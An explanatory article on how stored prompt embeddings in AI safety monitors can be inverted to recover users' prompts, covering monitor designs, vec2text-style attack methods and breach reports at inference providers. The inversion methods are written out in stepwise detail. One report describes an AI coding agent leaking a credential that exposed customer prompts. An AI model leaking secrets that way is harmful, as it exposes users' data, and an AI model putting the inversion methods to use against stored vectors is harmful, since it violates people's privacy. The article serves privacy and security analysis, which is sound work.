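# Privacy risks of storing and sharing prompt embeddings for safety monitoring

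## What a safety monitor stores and who could misuse it

Companies that run language models use safety monitors to watch for misuse, such as attempts to write malware, defraud others or trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A monitor may judge a prompt (the text a user sends to the model) when it arrives or weeks later from logs. Some monitors analyze an embedding of the prompt instead of its text. An embedding, also called a vector, is a fixed-length list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

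A safety monitor that keeps only embeddings may still be keeping prompts in a recoverable form. An embedding is a row of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that a model called an encoder produces from a text, and many organisations have treated it as a safe substitute for that text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested this assumption on three encoders. From embeddings produced by one of OpenAI's commercial encoders, they recovered 47.4% of a set of short health-related instructions, word for word apart from capitals and stray spaces. How much harm could follow depends on what the monitor stores, who gets hold of it, and what else that person has.

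### From a prompt to a vector

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers, or vector, for each token in a table. The encoder's layers then adjust each token's vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". At this point there is one vector per token, so a prompt of twelve tokens has twelve vectors.

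Pooling merges the token vectors into one, usually by averaging them element by element, although some encoders use the vector of a single designated token instead. Many systems then scale the result to length 1. The number of values in the final vector depends on the encoder, not the text. Among the encoders that Elaasar and Lopes tested, the open model GTR-base produces 768 values, Mistral's mistral-embed 1,024 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small 1,536.

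To compare two embeddings, a monitor normally computes their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors *a* and *b* it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching positions and |*a*| is the length of *a*. A value of 1 means the same direction.

Suppose an encoder produces only three numbers per token and maps the two tokens of the prompt "open locks" to (2, 4, 1) and (4, 4, −1). Their average is (3, 4, 0), a vector of length 5. Suppose also that the averages for "force doors" and "bake bread" are (4, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 4), which have the same length. The similarity of "open locks" to "force doors" is then (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to "bake bread" is (3×3 + 4×0 + 0×4) / 25 = 0.36. A monitor looking for burglary advice would group "open locks" with "force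 doors", although they share no word.

Real embeddings are large enough to hold the wording of a short prompt even after averaging, though a vector of three numbers would not be. At the usual 32 bits per number, a 1,536-number embedding takes up 6,144 bytes, some 75 to 100 times the size of the 60- to 80-character instructions in the experiment above. Size alone does not prove that the embedding retains the text, but it does mean that the format does not force the encoder to discard it.

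### What monitors do with the vectors

Some uses of embeddings need hardly any storage. Others work only if the service keeps a vector for every prompt it has ever received.

A monitor that uses a classifier needs to store the least. Engineers embed prompts that reviewers have labelled as misuse or harmless, then train a small model to turn each vector into a score. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. In 2024, Ayub and Majumdar trained standard classifiers on embeddings from off-the-shelf encoders to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a text so that the model follows them as if they came from its operator. This was a research experiment, not a provider's production monitor, but the method needs so little computing power that anyone could run it. A related design skips the separate encoder and uses activations, the numbers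 that the language model itself computes while processing a text. The service can discard the vector once it has the score, but teams have a motive to keep some vectors because they will want to retrain the classifier.

Similarity search needs a permanent store, though possibly a small one. The service keeps embeddings of known attacks, compares each new prompt with all of them, and raises an alarm when the cosine similarity passes a threshold. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that matches compressed, randomised embeddings of attacks across separate services. In principle a store like this holds only attackers' text, but Gill and colleagues point out that automated defences sometimes flag harmless prompts that contain sensitive personal data. Such a prompt goes into the attack library along with the real attacks.

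Clustering is used to find misuse that nobody has yet described. The monitor groups nearby vectors, and an analyst investigates groups that are new or growing unusually fast. Anthropic's Clio, which clusters short summaries of conversations, is the best-known system of this type. A cluster of attacks stands out only against normal use, so clustering requires embedding ordinary people's conversations in bulk.

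The last use requires keeping the most data. When a security team discovers an attack, it wants to know who used it before and how often. Gill and colleagues make this a central part of their case. They argue that an attack one service detects today may have gone unnoticed in another for months, and that analysts have no good way to search for earlier instances across services. Embeddings make the search easy, because the team can embed the new attack and look for close neighbours among the old vectors. But the team can find only what the service kept. Nobody knows in advance which prompts will matter, so the service has to keep a vector for every prompt, for as far back as it hopes to search. Disk space is not an obstacle, since a million vectors of 1,536 numbers fill about six gigabytes.

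A vector store becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful, because a store that lets someone answer questions about last spring's traffic contains that traffic in some form.

### What providers say they keep

The large providers publish how long they keep prompts and the results of their safety checks. According to its 2025 privacy pages, Anthropic could keep inputs and outputs flagged by its classifiers for up to two years, and the classification scores for up to seven. OpenAI's developer documentation set a normal limit of thirty days for abuse-monitoring logs, or longer where the law requires it. These logs can contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Under its Gemini API terms, Google kept the prompts and outputs it logged to detect abuse for 55 days. Companies revise these periods often, so these figures may be out of date.

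None of the three policies specified whether the company stores embeddings of users' prompts. OpenAI's category of derived data is broad enough to include embeddings, but OpenAI did not say that it includes them. An outsider therefore cannot tell from these policies whether a company keeps the embedding of a deleted prompt, or for how long.

Anthropic's retention periods allow it to keep a safety score five years longer than the flagged text. The company also kept safety classifier results for business customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which a provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. A score is a single number that reveals little about the prompt's wording. An embedding is also derived data, but a provider that applied the same rule to embeddings would be storing much more of the prompt's content.

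### Two million planted secrets

In 2026, researchers found a way to test from outside whether AI services follow their data retention policies. Moore (2026) reported the results for Dragos, an industrial security company, on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Between July and November, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026), each prompt contained a unique web link and a unique set of canary credentials, which were keys that log in to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. If somebody opened the link or tried the key, the researchers knew that a person or a program had read that prompt, and which service had received it.

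The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders had been copying data inside three inference providers, the companies that run models on behalf of others. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, the thief took every request the researchers sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic as it arrived. A promise not to store prompts afterwards doesn't prevent that kind of theft. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Real customers' prompts were passing through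 the same machines, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Other leaks required no break-in. On a marketplace where the cheapest seller wins each request, sellers turned on logging and collected the requests they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. The Hacker News reports that one of them took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in. A key this person tried had reached the marketplace through another company's router, which forwarded some of its traffic there without telling its customers.

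The researchers also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab fetched the links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", the share was about two thirds. One link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, twenty-four days after the team sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have seen a saved copy of the whole prompt.

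OpenRouter, the gateway through which many customers reach these providers, reacted within days. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. It also said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

In reply to that announcement, the Chinese developer MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring system had been extracting web addresses from some of the requests that other companies forwarded to it, writing them to a security log and automatically visiting some of them. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), anoni.net's Chinese-language account, reports that the affected requests included ones marked for zero retention. MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the confirmed forwarding routes and deleted the logged addresses.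 It found no other disclosure of prompts or responses to third parties in the requests it examined. Even by MiniMax's own account, a security system kept parts of users' prompts after those users had asked for nothing to be kept. This could happen without bad intent because the monitor had its own log, which the retention setting did not cover.

The three breaches in the experiment are a minimum, because a canary reveals only a reader who acts on the secret, and someone who copies the prompt and does nothing leaves no sign. The experiment also sent the secrets as text rather than as embeddings. A thief who took only the vectors would have to reconstruct a random key exactly before using it could trigger a canary, and such a key is probably among the hardest things to recover from an embedding. A provider could therefore lose its entire vector store without triggering any of its canaries.

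### Who might obtain the vectors

Vectors sit in more places than the main database. Elaasar and Lopes mention caches, traffic between a company's internal services, and specialised vector databases such as Pinecone, Weaviate and Chroma. Their model of the attacker is a useful baseline. The attacker has one or more stolen vectors, knows which encoder produced them, and has black-box access to it, meaning they can send it texts and see the embeddings that come back but cannot look inside it. That is enough to create training data, since anyone with this access can embed a few million public sentences and pair each one with its vector. With a commercial encoder, the access costs no more than an ordinary customer account.

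People who come by the vectors in other ways may hold a good deal more than this.

| Who | Access to the encoder | Real prompts paired with their vectors | User metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Yes, if the encoder is public or on sale; a private one only if the break-in reaches it | Only if text logs were within reach | Often, since account data tends to sit nearby |
| Employee | Yes | Often, through debugging and review tools | Often |
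| Storage vendor | Yes, if the encoder is public or the vendor runs it for the customer | Yes, if the customer stores text beside the vectors | Whatever fields the customer attaches |
| Partner | Yes, because matching requires the same encoder | Yes, from the partner's own traffic | Whatever the sender includes |
| Court or opposing party | By order | By order, if the text still exists | By order |

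Intruders have already stolen user data from an AI provider. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in the software that runs the company's models. The intruder downloaded the names and email addresses of about a hundred users and took chat histories and logs from eighteen AI agents. On 8 November the same person could also have watched live requests on one server, including requests in the service's confidential mode. If such a network had held a store of prompt embeddings, the intruder would have taken it along with the list of users it came from. That combination does the most damage because a sentence about an illness, reconstructed from an embedding, can then be tied to a named person.

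Stored prompts may be exposed without a break-in. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an AI coding agent at Together AI, another inference provider, published a credential in a public code repository. The credential gave access to a private repository on Hugging Face, a hosting site for models and datasets, where the company had put samples of customers' prompts for software testing. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) confirms that the prompts dated from June and July. Staff had made this side collection with permission and for a sensible purpose. A set of embeddings kept to retrain a classifier would be a similar collection, and people are likely to guard it less carefully if they believe that vectors are not personal data.

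When a vendor holds the data, the user may not know that the vendor exists. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that a breach at Fireworks AI exposed some people's conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking product. Using a hosted vector database adds one more company that holds the data. Customers commonly store the original text next to each vector to make search results readable, in which case the vendor doesn't need to reconstruct the text from the vectors.

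Misuse by employees is harder to document because companies seldom publish cases. The closest example is the Feishu episode, in which somebody with access to a saved prompt pasted part of it into a workplace chat. An employee can also use the simplest attack, which is to embed a guess about what a particular person asked and check whether a stored vector matches.

A partner receives vectors by agreement, such as another service that wants warning of new attacks. Encryption in transit does not protect the vectors from a partner, because the partner is the intended recipient. The sender also cannot keep the encoder secret. Vectors from different encoders are not comparable, so the partner must embed its own traffic with the same encoder to find matches. This lets it create as many prompt-vector pairs as it likes from real prompts that resemble the sender's. If the partner, or someone who steals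 its data, tries to recover the sender's prompts, they start with better data than the baseline assumes.

Courts can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI had to keep adding new logs to that archive until September. In November, the court ordered it to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. Those orders dealt with text, but a party that learned of a vector store could request it too, along with the encoder. If the provider had already deleted the prompts, the vectors would be the best remaining record of them.

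### Measuring how much of a text comes back

Researchers who reconstruct texts from embeddings, an attack with the name embedding inversion, mostly report their success in three measures.

Exact match is the share of texts that the attacker recovers word for word. The matching rule varies, so Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitals and surrounding spaces, while a stricter study would count a missing capital as a failure. Length matters even more, because one wrong word makes a long passage count as a failure. A rate for sentences of 60 to 80 characters therefore cannot be compared with a rate for whole paragraphs.

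Token F1 measures the overlap between the tokens in the recovered text and the true text, regardless of order. Precision *P* is the share of the recovered tokens that occur in the true text, and recall *R* is the share of the true tokens that the attacker recovered. F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in some papers.

BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation, does take order into account. It looks at sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, computes for each length the share *p* of the recovered sequences that also occur in the true text, and combines the four:

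BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

The factor *B* lowers the score when the recovered text is shorter than the true text and is 1 otherwise. BLEU uses the same scales as F1.

Take the true prompt "my son has severe asthma and lives in Leeds", count each word as one token, and compare two imperfect reconstructions.

| Recovered text | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
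| my son has severe eczema and lives in Leeds | no | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| asthma my son in Leeds | no | 0.71 | 0 |

The first reconstruction gets eight of the nine words right and scores well on both partial measures, but it names the wrong disease. The second has no run of three words in common with the original, so its BLEU is zero, yet it reveals the child's illness and the city. The second is the worse privacy leak. Elaasar and Lopes note that they did not separately measure the recovery of names, numbers or sensitive attributes. A low BLEU score in an inversion study is therefore weak evidence that a stored prompt is safe, but a high exact-match rate is strong evidence that prompts of that length and type are unsafe.

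## Recovering prompts with a trained inverter

Researchers recover text from embeddings by training an inverter, a model that takes an embedding and predicts the text it was made from. An attacker who can query the encoder could not feasibly embed every possible text until one matched, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁷¹ sequences of 16 tokens. Early inverters recovered only some of the words, but since 2023 inverters have recovered many short texts exactly.

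### From loose words to sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, trained a small network to recover the words of a sentence, but not their order, from the sentence's embedding. On 100,000 sentences from books, the network's F1 scores ranged from 55 to 74 out of 100 across four encoders. Training it on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the scores by less than five points, although the Wikipedia training set had four times as many sentences. An attacker therefore did not need training text of the same kind as the victim's.

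A list of the words in a sentence may not be enough to determine its meaning. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, point out that the words "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" fit two sentences with opposite meanings. They also found that earlier attacks mostly returned words such as "a", "to" and "you". Their own attack, GEIA, trains a GPT-2-type language model to write the original sentence word by word. It puts the embedding, resized if necessary, in the first token's position. Because each new word depends on the embedding and the words before it, the output is a fluent sentence.

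On chat messages of about twelve words, GEIA recovered between 28% and 56% of the named entities (such as people, places and organisations), depending on the encoder. The word-list attacks recovered less than 1%. On sentences from Wikipedia, GEIA's share dropped to between 15% and 18%. It often recovered the general meaning of a sentence but not its details. Given the embedding of a question about the population of Fresno, it failed to name the city in seven of ten attempts, though most attempts produced a question about a city's population in 2010.

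In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments. Most of GEIA's scores were within one or two percentage points of the originals, but the word-list attacks did better than Li and colleagues had reported. On the Wikipedia sentences, one of them had a higher F1 score than GEIA with all five encoders. But that attack recovered less than 3% of the named entities, so its F1 score came mostly from common words that reveal little.

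### How vec2text works

GEIA generates a sentence in one pass without checking the result. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, which adds that check. Most later work on embedding inversion builds on this method.

Let *e* be the stolen embedding and φ(*x*) the embedding that the encoder produces for a text *x*. The attacker looks for

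x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(*x*), *e*),

the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the stolen one. Anyone with black-box access can compute this score for any candidate text. A score of exactly 1 means that the candidate is almost certainly the original, because different texts very rarely share an embedding. The attacker can therefore tell which reconstructions are right without ever seeing the originals.

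The attack starts with a guess at the prompt from an inverter, a language model of about 235 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model normally takes a sequence of token vectors as input, so a small additional network converts the single embedding into sixteen vectors of the right size, which the model processes like a short text. It then generates the guess by choosing the most probable token at each position.

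Next, the attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets back its embedding, *ê*. If *ê* differs from *e*, the guess is wrong, and the difference between the two vectors contains information about how.

A second model, the corrector, uses that information to revise the guess. Its input consists of the stolen embedding *e*, the guess's embedding *ê*, the difference *e* − *ê*, and the words of the guess. Each of the three vectors becomes sixteen token-sized vectors, so the input for a 32-token guess is a sequence of 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 vectors. Morris and colleagues ran the first inverter over the training texts, embedded its guesses, and trained the corrector to produce the true text from each wrong guess. They trained it to make only one correction, but an attacker can apply it repeatedly, embedding each revision before making the next.

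Morris and colleagues illustrate this process with a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The inverter recovered his name on its first attempt, and the corrections fixed the rest of the sentence.

| Guess | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| Second | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
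| Third | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Fourth | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The second guess had a similarity of 0.99 despite naming the wrong day and the wrong town, so a high similarity does not guarantee that the facts are right. The remaining difference of 0.01 was still enough for the corrector to find both errors. The third guess lacked only a comma after "August", which the fourth added.

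An attacker who corrects one guess at a time can get stuck when no revision improves the score. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several guesses. With a beam width of *b*, the corrector writes *b* revisions of each of *b* guesses. The attacker embeds all *b*² candidates and keeps the *b* closest to the target. At a width of eight, the widest that Morris and colleagues tried, each round checks up to 64 candidates, and fifty rounds check up to 3,200. For texts of 32 tokens, that is about 100,000 tokens, which would have cost about one cent to embed at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

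The attack is strong because it queries the encoder repeatedly. In one comparison on 32-token texts, a corrector that received the embedding of each guess recovered 52.0% of the texts exactly after fifty rounds, while a corrector that did not receive it recovered 4.2%. The first guess hardly matters, since vec2text recovered 50.0% of the texts in twenty rounds when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess. Running a private encoder and keeping outsiders from querying it therefore removes most of vec2text's effectiveness, although some newer attacks need far fewer pairs of texts and embeddings.

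### What vec2text recovered in 2023

Morris and colleagues attacked two encoders, the open model GTR-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. They trained the GTR inverter on five million Wikipedia passages and the OpenAI inverters on MS MARCO, a collection of short web passages. The slowest model took about two days to train on four GPUs. These are their results on new texts from the same collections, using embeddings without added noise or rounding.

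| Encoder and text length | Correction | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | none | 31.9 | 67 | 0% |
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 50 rounds | 85.4 | 97 | 40.6% |
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 50 rounds and beam search | 97.3 | 99 | 92.0% |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens | none | 26.2 | 61 | 0% |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens | 50 rounds and beam search | 83.4 | 96 | 60.9% |
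| ada-002, about 81 tokens | none | 17.0 | 54 | 0.6% |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens | 50 rounds and beam search | 55.0 | 84 | 8.0% |

Without correction, the inverter almost never recovered a text exactly. Beam search more than doubled the exact-match rate in every setting. In the last row, a token F1 of 84 means that the attacker recovered most of the words of a typical passage, even though the final column alone looks reassuring.

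The same team also tested vec2text on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a hospital database. The published notes contain no real names, so the team used a version in which other researchers had inserted fake ones. It cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes with at least one name. Vec2text recovered 26.0% of the notes exactly and 89.2% of the full names, and the second figure matters more to somebody whose records are in the store. Before any correction, it recovered 10.8% of the full names. The inverter had been trained on Wikipedia, not medical records, and it garbled many of the notes' abbreviations. In one example it turned the surname "Arntson" into "Arpson" but still recovered that the patient was an infant on a breathing tube.

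### Repeating the attack in 2025

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the inverters that Morris and colleagues had published and reproduced the main results. The exact-match rate was 94.0% for 32-token texts embedded with GTR-base (originally 92.0%) and 8.1% for texts of about 81 tokens embedded with OpenAI's encoder (originally 8.0%).

Seputis and colleagues could not reproduce the result for OpenAI's encoder at 32 tokens. Their exact-match rate was 4.8%, compared with the original 60.9%. The comparison was not fair, because Morris and colleagues never released the inverter they had trained for texts of up to 32 tokens, and Seputis and colleagues had to use the one for texts of up to 128 tokens. This mismatch led them to test both available inverters on texts of many lengths. Each worked best on texts near the maximum length in its training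 data.

They had no clear explanation for why the longer inverter did poorly at 32 tokens. Short text alone cannot be the reason, because the same inverter reached a BLEU score of 95.1 on Quora questions, which average 16 tokens. The reason may be that the Quora questions were complete, while the 32-token texts were passages cut off partway through. A company that tests its own stored embeddings with a downloaded inverter may get a low recovery rate because the inverter suits texts of another length, but an attacker can train one that suits the company's texts.

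Results on unfamiliar kinds of text were also less stable than the original paper suggested. BLEU fell from 80.7 in the original to 57.7 in the repeat for tweets, and from 22.8 to 8.6 for biomedical texts. Seputis and colleagues suspect that Morris and colleagues used different versions of the inverter for some of these tests. Some of the original samples also had as few as 90 texts, while the repeat always used 200.

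Seputis and colleagues then tested the attack on passwords, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture. They took 1,000 passwords from each of three strength classes in a set leaked from a web-hosting company in 2015, and embedded each password separately.

| Password strength | Example | Average tokens | Exact match, ada-002 | Exact match, GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | sandy13 | 3.5 | 36% | 0% |
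| Medium | huevos1998 | 4.6 | 22% | 0% |
| Hard | 5V7bWkzQxNAPVBzI | 11.2 | 4% | 0% |

Neither inverter was trained on passwords. It is unclear why the GTR inverter failed completely, though its training set was smaller and its training texts were all longer than a password. The 4% for hard passwords is low but would be a serious loss in a large store. Some of these passwords contain ordinary words, which probably makes them easier to recover than random characters. People who paste a password into a prompt usually surround it with other text, and the experiment didn't test how much of the password can be recovered from the embedding of the whole prompt.

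### Attacking the embeddings of instructions

The experiment by Elaasar and Lopes, the source of the 47.4% figure for health-related instructions, uses text closer to what a safety monitor stores than Wikipedia passages and web snippets, because it includes instructions that people write to language models. It also covers newer commercial encoders. Elaasar and Lopes trained their own inverters and correctors, which shows that a second team could build the attack, not just run it.

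They used 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The general and health-related instructions came from a public collection of user instructions, with the health-related ones selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "hospital". A language model paraphrased the general instructions to make a third category. The other two categories were sentences from Wikipedia and snippets of Python, JavaScript and SQL code. The attack ran for at most five rounds of correction, without beam search. These are the exact-match rates.

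| Category | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

OpenAI's encoder leaked the most in every category, and GTR-base, the oldest of the three, leaked the least. OpenAI's vectors are twice as long as GTR's, but the encoders also differ in training and design. Elaasar and Lopes did not compare different vector lengths from the same encoder, so length may not explain the difference in leakage.

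Health questions, which can be sensitive, were the easiest to recover with all three encoders. Elaasar and Lopes think stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have helped. An inverter has learned which sentences are common, so it needs less information from the vector to recover a common one. The results for the paraphrased instructions fit this explanation. These instructions asked for the same things as the general instructions in less usual words, and their exact-match rate was lower for every encoder. The experiment cannot confirm the explanation, because paraphrasing also changes other things, such as the number of tokens.

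An attacker could still have learned a great deal from many of the failed reconstructions. One original prompt was a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults. The reconstruction from OpenAI's encoder was a question about the symptoms and treatment of type 2 diabetes, which counts as a failure even though it names the disease. By contrast, a one-line function that adds two numbers came back with new variable names and the body "return return", which does not run.

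The attack was within reach of a university group. Elaasar and Lopes trained on about 8.8 million web passages, using five professional graphics cards. For OpenAI's encoder, training took about 13 hours for the inverter and 48 for the corrector, or roughly 310 hours on a single card. Training took about as long for Mistral's encoder and about half as long for GTR-base. An attacker has to do this training only once per encoder. Reconstructing 800 texts from OpenAI's encoder then took about 55 minutes on one card, or four seconds per text. At that speed, a million stored vectors would take about seven weeks on one card or about a day on fifty, if OpenAI allowed that many queries.

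Elaasar and Lopes state some limits that suggest a determined attacker could do better. Five rounds without beam search is a weak setting, given how much Morris and colleagues gained from fifty rounds and beam search. The inverters had also trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, while a text of 60 to 80 characters has only about 15 to 20. The 2025 results suggest that training on shorter texts would help. An attacker with real prompts, such as a partner with its own traffic, could train on those.

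Other limits mean the numbers could be too high or too low. Elaasar and Lopes trained each model once and report no margins of error, so small gaps between categories or encoders may be due to chance. They tested only English texts and one method of attack, and another method might rank the encoders differently. The health-related texts are questions about health, not patient records.

They also ran no control in which the inverter received a wrong embedding or none, so they cannot tell how much of a reconstruction came from the vector and how much from patterns the inverter learned in training. This matters most for near misses, because an inverter that has learned what questions usually look like will produce something that resembles a health question even from a poor vector. The inverter is much less likely to have reproduced nearly half of 800 instructions word for word without information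 from their embeddings.

### Why length matters

In almost every experiment with vec2text, longer texts are recovered less accurately. Across the collections that Morris and colleagues tested, token F1 fell from 98.6 for 16-token questions to 51.5 for news articles cut to 128 tokens, and BLEU fell from 95.5 to 14.5.

Exact match declines partly because longer prompts have more tokens to get right. If an attacker recovers each token correctly with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect reconstruction is 0.99³² ≈ 72% for 32 tokens, 44% for 81 and 5% for 300, even though per-token accuracy is the same.

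Pooling can explain the fall in token F1, which the previous explanation does not cover. An encoder that averages its token vectors gives each token about 1/16 of the weight in a 16-token text and about 1/300 in a 300-token text. In the longer text, replacing one name with another barely changes the embedding, so the corrector gets a weaker signal and more wrong texts score almost as well as the right one.

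The vector itself has room for far more text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes adjusting a vector's numbers until it made a fixed language model write out a chosen text. Up to 1,568 tokens fitted into one vector. The limit depended on how well the model could predict the text as well as on its length, with predictable text taking up less room. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) repeated the exercise, adding one token at a time until reconstruction failed, and found that the limit also depends on which language model reads the vector. These vectors were made to store text, whereas an encoder learns to place similar texts close together and has no need to keep every word. A long prompt's protection therefore comes from the encoder's training rather than the vector's capacity, and a designer cannot assume that the next encoder will discard as much.

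As texts get longer, their topic remains easier to recover than their wording. *Rep2Text* (2025) reports a related test on a language model's internal vectors at the last token of a text. The score for recovering individual words fell from 0.46 for 16-token texts to 0.30 at 128 tokens, and was still 0.30 at 256. Scores for word order and names kept falling, but the score for topic was still 0.68 at 256 tokens. The exact figures do not apply to an encoder's embeddings, which are a different kind of vector, but the pattern resembles the one for vec2text.

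Embedding a long prompt as one vector therefore gives some protection to its wording but little to its subject. Many systems split long texts into chunks and embed each one separately, which removes much of that protection because the attacker then only has to invert short texts. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on clinical trial summaries averaging 304 tokens. They scored each reconstruction by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the true summary. The published Vec2text inverter scored 0.70 from one embedding of the whole summary, and 0.77 after further training on such summaries. When they embedded and inverted each section separately and joined the results, the published inverter scored 0.82 without further training.

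Better inverters can partly offset the difficulty of recovering long texts. Ondov and colleagues also built an inverter around an eight-billion-parameter language model, more than thirty times the size of vec2text's. It scored up to 0.87 for closeness in meaning from a single embedding of the whole summary, though that score does not show that the doses or patient numbers were right. The test used a different encoder, but it does show that vec2text's poor performance on long texts is partly due to its own limitations. Today's open models are considerably stronger than the 2024 model that Ondov and colleagues used.

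Chunk size therefore affects privacy, and the monitor's designer can choose it. For chunks of about 30 tokens, the relevant comparison is the 2023 exact-match rates of 61% and 92%. At about 80 tokens, an attacker would seldom recover a chunk exactly but could expect to get most of its words. If neighbouring chunks overlap, as they do in many search systems, two vectors encode the same words, so an attacker could check one reconstruction against the other. If a store keeps vectors for both the whole prompt and its chunks, the prompt is as exposed as the chunks are. Larger chunks can make the monitor less effective, because one harmful sentence in a long and otherwise harmless conversation barely changes the average. The monitor may miss that sentence for the same reason that an attacker cannot recover it.

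## Attacks with little data or no access to the encoder

A monitor's stored vectors can reveal information about prompts even if outsiders cannot query the encoder, or if only a few prompts have ever leaked together with their vectors. Training an inverter takes millions of embeddings from the victim's encoder, but since 2024 researchers have built attacks for both situations. These attacks seldom recover a prompt word for word, though several recover its topic and some recover names or illnesses.

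### Imitating the encoder

Suppose an attacker has a leaked backup containing 8,000 prompts with their vectors, as well as many other vectors whose prompts the service has deleted. The attacker cannot query the encoder. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) showed how to build a substitute for the encoder, called a surrogate encoder.

They took a public encoder and added a small layer that converts its output into vectors of the victim's length. They trained only this layer, using the leaked pairs, to bring each converted vector close to the victim's vector for the same text and to give any two texts the same cosine similarity in both sets. They also trained another small model to tell converted vectors from real ones, and trained the added layer to produce vectors that this model would mistake for real. The public encoder and the added layer together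 form a surrogate that the attacker can query without limit, generating as many text-vector pairs as an inverter needs. How well that inverter works on the victim's vectors depends on how closely the surrogate matches the victim's encoder.

Huang and colleagues scored the results with Rouge-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Scores run from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as here. If the true prompt is "my son has severe asthma and lives in Leeds", the reconstruction "asthma my son in Leeds" scores 57, because the two share the four-word series "my son in Leeds".

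The new attack scored 22 on sentences from Wikipedia-based question-answer pairs, embedded with OpenAI's ada-002. GEIA, the earlier attack by Li and colleagues, scored 14 when trained directly on the same 8,000 leaked pairs. On news articles, the new attack scored 13 and GEIA scored 6. With another encoder, cutting the leak from 8,000 pairs to 500 lowered the new attack's score from 19 to 14 and more than halved the reconstructions' similarity in meaning to the originals.

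Scores this low mean most of the wording is wrong. But in a test on hospital notes, Huang and colleagues identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80% to 99% accuracy.

### Aligning two encoders with linear algebra

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, needed fewer pairs because they trained an inverter for their own encoder instead of imitating the victim's. They trained it on 150,000 public texts, then looked for a formula that converts the victim's vectors into their encoder's vectors.

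Let *V* be a table with one row for each leaked text, containing the victim's vector for that text, and let *A* contain the attacker's vectors for the same texts. The attacker wants a matrix *W* such that *VW* is as close as possible to *A*. Minimising the sum of the squared differences gives

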